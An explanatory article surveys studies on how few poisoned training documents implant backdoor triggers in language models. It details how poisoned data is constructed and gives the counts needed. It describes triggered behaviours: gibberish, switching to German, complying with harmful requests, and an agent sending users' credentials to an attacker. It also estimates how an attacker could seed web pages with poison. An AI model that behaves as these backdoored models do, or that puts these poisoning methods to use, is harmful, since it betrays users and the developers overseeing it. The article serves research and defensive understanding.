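# How cheaply arbitrary backdoor triggers can be implanted in large language models, and what that shows

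## What is a backdoor, and why does its cost matter for what training can instill?

A backdoor in a large language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present in its input. The trigger can be a string of characters, a name, a date or even the length of the input. The model's response to it is called the triggered behaviour. One way to create a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding texts to the training data in which the trigger and the behaviour occur together, so that the model learns to associate them. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, notes that backdoors are hard to spot because the model works normally when the trigger is absent. A good score on ordinary test data is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

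The cost of a backdoor here means the number of such texts needed to implant it. Security researchers want to know this number because anybody can put text on the web, where much training data comes from. It also bears on the more general question of how much training it takes to give a model a disposition that its earlier training did nothing to prepare it for.

Suppose a model answers English questions in English unless they contain the nonsense phrase "brindle ovo taspin", which makes it answer in German. The phrase is an arbitrary trigger, one with no prior connection in meaning to the behaviour it sets off. Writing German is a ready-made behaviour because the model could do it before anyone poisoned it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a similar backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They chose a language switch partly because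 it is easy to check and because the result does not depend much on how capable the model is.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and poisoned examples

Developers train a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, starts from a network whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) are random. The training text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), pretraining uses trillions of tokens, largely from the web, and takes months of computing for the big commercial models. Nobody labels the text, and automatic filters do most of the cleaning. The resulting model is good at continuing a text but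 not yet much use for answering questions.

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a much smaller and more specific data set, typically prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions, keep to a certain tone or refuse harmful requests. Because the model already has a general command of language, adapting it to a new task often takes minutes or hours.

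A poisoned example looks different in the two stages. In pretraining it is a document, for instance an English web page that contains "brindle ovo taspin" and carries on in German from there. In fine-tuning it is a prompt with the phrase in it, paired with a German answer. A clean example contains neither the trigger nor the triggered behaviour. The training algorithm treats both kinds alike, and Cheng and colleagues write what it does as the minimisation of one sum with two parts:

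total loss = Σ (loss on each clean example) + Σ (loss on each poisoned example)

The loss on an example is large when the model gives a low probability to the answer in the data. A model can make both the clean and poisoned parts of the loss small by learning the backdoor, which means answering in English when the phrase is absent and in German when it is present. But the clean part may have millions of terms and the poisoned part a hundred, so one might expect the clean examples to outweigh the poisoned ones. If so, whether the model learns the backdoor should depend on the proportion between them.

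### How to measure a backdoor

Suppose a researcher puts five questions to the German-switching model, each in three versions: as it stands, with the trigger added, and with a similar but wrong phrase added. The (invented) results are these:

| Question | No phrase | "brindle ovo taspin" | "brindle ovo taspet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | English | German | English |
| How long does an egg take to boil? | English | German | German |
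| Who wrote *Emma*? | English | German | English |
| Why is the sky blue? | English | English | English |
| How many legs has a spider? | English | German | German |

The attack success rate is the fraction of triggered prompts on which the model shows the triggered behaviour, here four out of five, or 80%. Clean accuracy is the fraction of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, here five out of five, or 100%. Near-trigger accuracy is the fraction of prompts with the similar but wrong phrase on which the model behaves normally, here three out of five, or 60%.

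None of these figures means much alone. A model that always answered in German would have an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy of 0% would show that it wasn't responding to a trigger. A model that switched to German at any odd string of words would score perfectly on both measures without having learned the specific phrase. Near-trigger accuracy detects this failure, so it is important for judging whether a model has learned an arbitrary trigger. The invented model above has learned its trigger only loosely.

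A fourth measure, perplexity, is for behaviours that nobody can simply count. It expresses how surprising a text is, given the probabilities that a model assigned to its tokens. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token given all the tokens before it) )

This equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. For the first question in the table, if each word counts as one token and every word of "The capital is Lima" has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. In the German answer, "Die Hauptstadt ist Lima", the first word is unexpected after an English question. If it has a probability of 1/512 and the other three words 1/2 each, the product is 1/4,096 and the perplexity is 8. Four tokens of gibberish with a probability of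 1/1,000 each have a perplexity of 1,000.

So a switch into fluent German barely raises perplexity, since only the first word is unexpected and a longer answer would dilute even that. Perplexity works well for gibberish, and Souly and colleagues use it for a second backdoor, in which the trigger makes the model produce random tokens. They compare the perplexity of the model's continuations with and without the trigger and count a rise of more than 50 as a success.

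### From stop signs to instruction tuning

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in a data set, and the poison share is the fraction of the training data they make up, measured in examples or tokens. If 100 of the 5,000 examples in a fine-tuning set are poisoned, the count is 100 and the share is 2%. If the developer then enlarges the set to 100,000 by adding clean examples, the count is still 100 but the share falls to 0.1%.

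In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits and added to its training data some digits with a small bright mark in one corner and a wrong label. The network read ordinary digits as well as an unpoisoned one did (an average error of 0.48% against 0.50%) and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the marked ones. In a second experiment, a road-sign network classified about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square the size of a sticky note. Gu and colleagues reported that the digit attack worked even when poisoned images made up "only" 10% of the training set, which suggests that people then considered 10% a small amount.

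Later the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) poisoned a much smaller share of the training data in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They wanted a face recognition system to mistake anyone showing a certain visual pattern for one chosen person. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, or less than 0.01%, gave an attack success rate above 90%. They criticised earlier poisoning studies for assuming shares as high as 20%, which no realistic attacker of a large system could reach.

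The figure people remember for language models is 100 poisoned examples, from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten classification data sets, five on sentiment and five on toxic comments, with roughly 500 samples each. They spread between 20 and 400 poisoned examples over five of the ten, to train the models to judge any text containing the name "James Bond" as positive. They then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen tasks that the models had not trained on, and counted how often a model called the texts positive. With 100 mislabelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model did so 92.8% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. When the poisoned examples were all correctly labelled, the rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and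 77.6% with 400.

Wan and colleagues also made the phrase "this talentless actor" trigger a positive verdict, and concluded that 100 examples can overwrite what a model learned about a phrase in pretraining. They found larger models easier to poison in the sentiment experiments, but not in a second attack meant to spoil the model's output on any task. In that attack, the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0 points on average and the 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9.

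The figure of 100 may not apply to larger datasets. The sentiment experiments used about 5,000 training samples in total, so 100 was around 2% of the data, and training went through the data ten times. Wan and colleagues did not hold the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data, so their result is equally consistent with 100 examples being enough regardless of dataset size and with 2% of the data being enough.

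Much of the literature expressed the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, cite attacks that work at shares of 0.01% and 0.001%, and point out that data sets with billions of samples are too big for anyone to check by hand. For pretraining, Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and others in which the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. That study trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. When the data set size is fixed, the amount of poisoned data and its share of the total always change together, so an experiment of this design cannot show which of them determines the outcome.

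### Why a fixed percentage stops making sense

In practice, bigger models are trained on more data. The standard rule comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a given computing budget between model size and training length. They concluded that the number of training tokens should double whenever the number of parameters doubles. They estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 67 billion on 1.5 trillion, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

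The consequence for poisoning is simple arithmetic. If an attacker plants k documents of t tokens each, and the model has N parameters, then

poison share ≈ (k × t) / (20 × N)

Each time the model doubles in size, the share halves if k stays constant, and k must double to keep the share constant. The table below shows both effects for poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments.

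| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 0.00003% | about 830,000 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | about 8.9 million |

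The last row departs from the rule of 20. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, the rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running it afterwards. Developers who expect many users often train a small model for far longer. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Such long training widens the gap between the two measures even further.

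It is much easier to imagine an attacker getting a few hundred pages into a training set than nine million. If a backdoor's success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, larger training sets would by themselves protect large models, and an attack that worked on a small laboratory model would be weak evidence about a commercial one. If it depended on the number of poisoned documents, larger training sets would give no such protection. Souly and colleagues tested the two possibilities and found that 250 documents sufficed in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which favours the second.

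### The costly-target claim

The same number matters to a debate about what training can instill in a model. According to the costly-target claim, training needs more data or pressure to instill a target that matches no concept the pretrained model already has. "Brindle ovo taspin" matches no such concept and has nothing to do with German. If a few hundred examples can teach a model to connect the two, and a larger model needs no more examples than a small one, then training appears to instill easily a target that the claim predicts should be hard.

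## How many poisoned documents does it take during pretraining?

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish takes somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and that number barely changes between a model of 600 million parameters and one of 13 billion. Souly and colleagues found this in October 2025 by training 72 models from scratch with different amounts of poison and measuring how each one responded to the trigger throughout training. This is the most direct method, but it also takes the most compute. In a second set of experiments, they used much less compute by starting from an existing model, Pythia, and varied the share and spacing of the poisoned examples.

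### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

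That gives 12 configurations, but across them the larger models also train on more clean data. If the 13-billion-parameter model had resisted the poison, either its size or its extra clean data could have been the reason. To separate the two, the researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the recommended data, again with all three poison counts, which added another 12 configurations. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters), because results can vary between runs. The smallest training set had 6 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion.

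The gibberish behaviour comes from the 2024 study by Zhang and others. It is useful because researchers can test for it at any point during pretraining. By contrast, a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code shows up reliably only after someone fine-tunes the model to write code, so each measurement would require an extra round of training.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, each poisoned document began with the opening of a real training document, cut off at a random point within the first 1,000 characters. Next came the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the model's entire vocabulary. Random tokens have no pattern, so a model predicts them best by spreading its probability over the whole vocabulary. A model that does this after the trigger will also write gibberish there, because it produces text by drawing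 tokens from the probabilities it assigns.

To measure success, the researchers had the model continue each of 300 clean excerpts twice at regular intervals during training, once as it stood and once with the trigger appended. The threshold for success was a rise in perplexity of 50, but the exact value hardly mattered because perplexity rose by more than 200 in successful runs.

### What 100, 250 and 500 documents did

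The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents at every model size and with every amount of clean data, but it worked at every size with 250. The table gives approximate values from Anthropic's graphs for the runs with 250 documents and the recommended amount of data. The fourth column converts the point at which perplexity began to climb into the number of poisoned documents the model had processed by then.

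| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents seen when the rise began | Rise in perplexity by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 110 | over 400 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 140 to 150 | over 400 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 140 to 150 | over 400 |

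The shares follow from Anthropic's figure of roughly 420,000 tokens for the 250 documents together, or 1,680 each. (The recipe above would suggest documents of only about 800 tokens, if four characters of English make one token. Halving the length would halve every share in the table and leave the comparison between models as it is.)

The 600-million-parameter model was the last to respond and ended with the smallest rise, even though poison made up 22 times more of its data than of the largest model's. If the share determined success, it should have been the easiest to poison. When the researchers trained it on half the usual data with 100 poisoned documents, the poison came to about 168,000 of 6 billion tokens, or 0.0028%, and the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor from a share 17 times smaller. A percentage threshold could explain both results only if it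 fell steeply as models grew.

The runs with 500 documents were more uniform. All four models began to respond after 20 to 25% of training, by which point training had included 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and finished with rises of between about 355 and 460. Their curves overlap so much that the sizes are hard to tell apart, even though the share of poisoned documents differed by a factor of 22 between the smallest and largest models.

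Plotting perplexity against the number of poisoned documents seen, rather than the percentage of training completed, also lets us compare runs with different amounts of clean data. With the trigger present, the 600-million-parameter model's perplexity climbed after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model's climbed after about 100 to 200, again with half, the normal amount and double the data. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed low and flat in all these runs.

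A single measurement early in training could easily be mistaken for a successful attack. Near the start of training, the 600-million-parameter model already had a perplexity of 200 to 350 after the trigger, though it had seen hardly any poison. This fell to between 50 and 100 before the backdoor began to push it up. Presumably an unfamiliar string is enough to disrupt the predictions of a model that has barely learned English.

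The results do not rule out some effect of clean data. Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that larger models learn more from each poisoned document while larger training sets weaken the backdoor slightly, and that the two effects may roughly cancel out. Their best evidence against a strong effect of clean data comes from the runs with half and double the data, where model size stays fixed, but these runs cover only a fourfold range and only the two smaller models. The term "near-constant" in the paper's title is accurate for models and training sets that grow together, as they usually do.

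The gibberish measurements also don't show how precisely the models learned the trigger. They compare excerpts with the trigger to excerpts with nothing added, so a model that produced gibberish after any strange tag in angle brackets would score just as well. The Pythia experiments test for this.

### Varying the share and the spacing

Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, which also published checkpoints, copies of each model saved at various points in training. Souly and colleagues could load a checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, restore the state of the training algorithm and resume training on new data, some of it poisoned. This takes far less compute than starting from scratch.

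Here the trigger was a phrase of three Latin-looking words, and it was meant to make the model switch from English to German. To make a poisoned example, the researchers took a passage of 2,048 tokens, inserted the trigger at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a machine translation into German. They would have preferred to test a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. But a model that has only been pretrained continues harmful text with more harmful text whether or not the trigger is present, so they could not have measured that backdoor's effect until after safety training.

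The researchers tested a wider range of ratios of poisoned to clean data than in the runs from scratch. Attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. With a higher share of poisoned data, the backdoor appeared after fewer training steps, which is consistent with the model reaching the necessary number sooner.

The same share of poisoned data can be spread across training in different ways. A language model updates its parameters after each batch of examples, which for Pythia means 1,024 passages. To poison 1% of the data, one can put about 10 poisoned passages into every batch, or about 100 into every tenth batch and none into the rest. Souly and colleagues separately varied how often poisoned batches occurred and what share of each one was poisoned.

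When the number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch was fixed, the attack needed the same total number of poisoned examples regardless of how many clean batches came in between. Putting more poisoned examples in each poisoned batch raised the total needed to reach a given attack success rate, although it slightly reduced the number of training steps.

Souly and colleagues guess that success depends partly on how many successive gradient steps involve poison, as well as on the number of poisoned examples. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. It takes one step per batch, using the average over the batch's examples:

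change in parameters = −(learning rate) × (1/1,024) × Σ (gradient for each example)

Training computes all the gradients in a batch from the same version of the model, so a hundred poisoned examples in one batch produce nearly the same correction a hundred times. If the examples are spread across a hundred batches, the model has already learned from the earlier ones when each new correction is computed, so the correction targets the remaining error.

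By the formula alone, if the steps were tiny, a hundred poisoned examples would move the parameters equally far whether they were spread over many steps or concentrated in a few, because their contributions add up. Spreading them out can help only if the model changes appreciably from one poisoned step to the next, or if something reduces the effect of concentrated examples. The optimisers that developers commonly use for language models do roughly the latter, because they rescale each step so that a gradient ten times as large doesn't produce a step ten times as long. Souly and colleagues offer the role of successive steps only as a hypothesis, and their density results do not distinguish between these explanations.

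If the guess is right, poison from the open web ends up in the most efficient arrangement without any effort by the attacker. At Pythia's batch size of about 2.1 million tokens, the 260 billion tokens of the largest gibberish run would fill some 124,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered among them at random, only about one batch in 500 would contain any poison, almost always a single document, so nearly every poisoned document would get its own gradient step.

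### Poisoning early and late

The researchers also tested whether a model becomes harder to poison once it has seen a lot of clean text. They took checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches and trained each on ten more batches of only poisoned examples. The earliest checkpoint had seen about 73 billion tokens and the latest about 298 billion. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches.

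For this comparison the researchers set the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, to the same low value at all three points. Developers normally lower it during training, so a difference between early and late poisoning could otherwise have come from the step size instead of the clean data. When they repeated the experiment with Pythia's original learning rates, the attack needed roughly the same number of batches, though the results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

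Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, far more than the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiments. Part of this gap may come from the change in behaviour rather than from density, but 250 is not a general figure even within the same paper.

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Pythia results by symbolic regression, a method in which a computer searches through many possible equations for a simple one that matches the data. The result was

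attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

where β measures the amount of poison. The paper defines β as the number of poisoned examples, but the formula matches the experiment only if β counts full batches. It then gives 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in it at all. That is a striking result, though a weak kind of evidence, since many equations fit so narrow a range of data and the researchers themselves caution that the outcome depends on which mathematical operations they allow.

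Clean accuracy did not drop, meaning the model kept writing English when the trigger was absent. Near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat because the model sometimes switched to German after a similar but wrong phrase, but it recovered nearly all of this accuracy when ordinary training resumed. The poison did no measurable harm to the model's general abilities either. After five poisoned batches and 995 clean ones, its scores on eight standard tests of language and reasoning were within one percentage point of the original model's.

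### Bigger models and harder behaviours

The experiments only place the threshold between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, because nobody trained a model with a number in between. For the larger models, the point at which perplexity starts to rise suggests a value in the lower part of that range. However, a run with 500 poisoned documents in total reaches its 125th much earlier in training than a run with only 125 would, and this difference in timing could matter.

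Extrapolating to commercial models means going far beyond what the study tested. Its training sets range from 6 to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 58 times as many as the largest of these sets. No run in the study used more than 40 tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. The results show only that the required number of poisoned documents did not noticeably grow over the range tested. Anthropic also leaves open whether the pattern continues in larger models.

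It also leaves open whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours. More recently, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoned only the pretraining data, and then turned each model into an agent through several stages of clean training. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. The table shows the success rates for a trigger made of rare characters, with each model trained on its own recommended amount of data.

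| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | not reported | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | not reported | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With a second trigger, ordinary file paths containing a company's name, 250 documents produced no successes at any of the three sizes. The comparison with Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments isn't quite fair, because the reported shares imply that these documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. But 2,500 of them, containing about 500,000 tokens, still achieved almost nothing.

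To count as a success here, a backdoor had to form, survive the later training and then produce a working command in a format absent from the poisoned documents. The models may therefore have learned something from 250 documents during pretraining even where the attack failed. Still, the failures mean that 250 documents can't be assumed to be enough for backdoors in general. The table also can't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour, because each entry is a single run and the rate for 50,000 documents rises and then falls as the models grow. The runs that Hu and colleagues repeated varied widely by chance. With poison at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%.

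In those runs, where every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens and the same poison, average success with the rare characters also rose with model size, from 2.1% in the smallest model to 4.0% and then 10.5% in the largest. This fits the idea that bigger models learn more from each poisoned document, which is one of the two effects that may have cancelled out in the gibberish experiments.

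### Where the share still matters

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found this in their fine-tuning runs, and so did *SilentCall* (2026), which reports a threshold of roughly 750 to 1,000 examples for a hidden tool-use backdoor. In two 2026 pretraining studies that measured other kinds of damage, the share played a larger role.

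Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. They kept the poison at fixed shares of 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. Straight after pretraining, the resulting bias was about equally strong in small and large models, particularly at the higher shares. The largest model was trained on 20 times as many tokens as the smallest, and therefore on 20 times as much poison, so one might have expected it to show a stronger bias if only the number of poisoned documents mattered. The effect may have reached its ceiling. The web also contains a lot of other text about Boeing and Airbus, which shifts the model's bias in other directions, whereas hardly any ordinary document affects what a model learns about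 a nonsense trigger such as a made-up tag.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, did not look at triggers at all. They measured how much a model's predictions of clean text deteriorate when part of its training data is corrupted, and found that the relationship approximately follows a power law:

relative increase in perplexity on clean text ≈ C × (poison share)^a

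Both C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. For general quality, then, the poisoned share of the data is a sensible measure, and diluting the poison helps. This is consistent with the gibberish results. A few hundred documents among billions of tokens are far too few to make a model noticeably worse at ordinary text, which is why the perplexity without the trigger stayed flat, but they can be enough to determine what the model does after a string that occurs nowhere else.

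### Getting 250 documents into the training set

The figure of 250 counts only documents that the model trains on, and text posted on the web may not reach the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on public web pages. In their sample, 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of comments survived the extraction of plain text from the page, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Multiplied together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to attempt to post on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

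Their estimate also assumes the poison looks like a normal comment. They separately tested what happens when a language model rewrites web text before training. About two thirds of the false claims in their poisoned texts survived the rewriting, but the signal from gibberish poison disappeared.

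## How many poisoned examples does it take during fine-tuning, and what does the clean data do?

A few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to implant a backdoor during fine-tuning, and as in pretraining, the number hardly grows when researchers add clean data. But it varies a lot between experiments. A backdoor that made one model switch into German took 50 to 90 examples, a hidden command took about 1,000 in another, and a backdoor that entered through human preference ratings took roughly 2,000. The model also learns from clean examples when not to produce the behaviour, and in some recent experiments a backdoor formed only after researchers added them.

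### Fifty to ninety examples for a switch into German

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Their clean data paired questions with English answers. To poison a pair, they appended the three-word trigger from their Pythia experiments to the question and replaced the answer with a German translation. GPT-3.5 wrote the translations, which kept the German close to what the model would normally produce. They built data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, scattered the poisoned pairs throughout, and trained on each data set once.

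At all three dataset sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs, which is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest. Most settings had only two or three runs, and many at the largest size had one, so a modest effect of dataset size could have gone undetected. But the number of poisoned pairs needed did not grow in proportion to dataset size, because the largest dataset would then have needed 5,000 to 9,000.

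Changing the learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than a hundredfold increase in data did. With 1,000 pairs, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A poison count therefore applies only to a particular training setup, which an attacker who only supplies data doesn't choose.

### Complying with harmful requests

The second backdoor was closer to what a real attacker might want. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The training data consisted of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. The researchers increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained five models for most combinations of size and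 number of poisoned examples.

Again the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and the amount of clean data made little difference. The models also kept refusing when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of requests containing the trigger. It refused 100% of requests without the trigger and 93% of those with a slightly wrong one, so it had learned the specific phrase fairly well. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but the score of a model fine-tuned without any poison fell to 50%, so the damage came from the fine-tuning data in general.

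The researchers always included one refusal of an untriggered harmful request for each poisoned example, so the clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of ordinary instructions. These refusals teach the model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger is present. The runs therefore show that adding unrelated clean data doesn't remove the backdoor, but they don't test what happens when an attacker's poisoned examples outnumber the refusals.

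GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the same behaviour. Souly and colleagues could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

### A formula for the Llama runs

Using the same symbolic regression as for Pythia, the researchers fitted an equation to the Llama results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the total number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, the exponent 0.86^0 is 1, so the success rate is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%. As the exponent approaches zero, n raised to that exponent approaches 1 and the success rate levels off at 86%.

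To find the count needed for 80% success, set the left side to 0.8 and divide by 0.86, which gives n^(−0.86^b) = 0.93. Taking logarithms turns this into

0.86^b × ln n = 0.072

For n = 1,000, ln n is 6.9, so 0.86^b must be about 0.0105, and b is 30. For n = 100,000, ln n is 11.5, so 0.86^b must be about 0.0063, and b is 34.

| Total examples | Poisoned examples for 50% success | Poisoned examples for 80% success | Share at 80% success |
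|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 34 | 0.034% |

With a hundred times as much data, the attacker needs only four more poisoned examples, because b depends on n only through the logarithm of log n. By the same formula, 80% success would take only 38 poisoned examples even with ten billion training examples.

Nobody should rely on that last figure. The equation is a fit to data sets of up to 100,000 examples, and it has visible flaws even there. Its ceiling of 86% lies below the 96% that one of the poisoned Llama models reached. The corresponding formula for GPT-3.5's switch into German is

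attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

and it puts 80% success at 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and 37 for n = 100,000, well below the 50 to 90 that the researchers observed. Rounding may be to blame. A base of 0.94 would also round to 0.9, and it would give 54 and 63. When one digit in a constant can nearly double the answer, the formula is useful for its shape, meaning a steep dependence on b and a very weak one on n, and not for exact counts.

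An attack's success also depends on which examples are poisoned. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes three backdoors in Llama-3-8B that shared the same clean data, trigger, behaviour and number of poisoned examples, and differed only in which examples from a common pool were poisoned. Their attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The paper's selection method raised the success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the best rival methods. Most of the counts in this literature come from randomly chosen examples, so they estimate how many a typical attack needs, and a skilled attacker could succeed with fewer.

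### A hidden command that took about a thousand examples

*SilentCall* (September 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on conversations in which it acts as a software agent. When the date in its instructions fell in 2026, the agent was supposed to issue an extra command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. Every poisoned conversation was a copy of a clean one with the year changed and the command inserted.

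A backdoor counted as learned if the attack success rate was at least 90%. No model learned it from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of a small data set. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. At a lower poison share of 25 to 35%, 22 of the 48 runs succeeded because their data sets were large enough to contain many poisoned examples.

This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though less strongly than the GPT-3.5 runs do. The smallest clean set had 795 examples, so no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples had a poisoned majority. Because each run went through its data twice, larger data sets also meant more training steps. The threshold is also imprecise. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in random seed and ended with almost the same training loss,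 but their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

The clean examples mattered for a different reason. In some runs the agent learned to issue the command regardless of the date. For the 63 runs that reached 90% attack success, the table shows how often the agents misfired, meaning they issued the command on prompts without the trigger.

| Clean examples | Runs that learned the behaviour | Of these, runs that misfired on at most 2% of prompts | Median misfire rate |
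|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The dividing line was roughly equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. Misfires stayed at or below 2% in 31 of the 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, but in only 7 of the 27 trained on fewer.

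The threshold may fall at that point because the evaluation always took the model's most probable output. If more than half of the training conversations contained the malicious command, a model that ignored the date would include the command in its most probable output every time. Ignoring the date becomes a poor strategy only when there are enough clean examples.

### When adding clean data creates the backdoor

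In SilentCall, a model trained with too little clean data learned the behaviour but also showed it without the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a model trained with no clean data showed no visible sign of learning anything. The name refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. This normally requires both models to start from the same parameters. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers, with no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these exchanges. The fine-tuned model never answered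 ordinary questions in German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael.

Next they mixed the same 5,000 exchanges with 100,000 clean ones, in which the model had continued number lists for other users, or for no named user, without any instruction about German. After training on the mixture, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. It responded in English when the prompt contained another name or no name.

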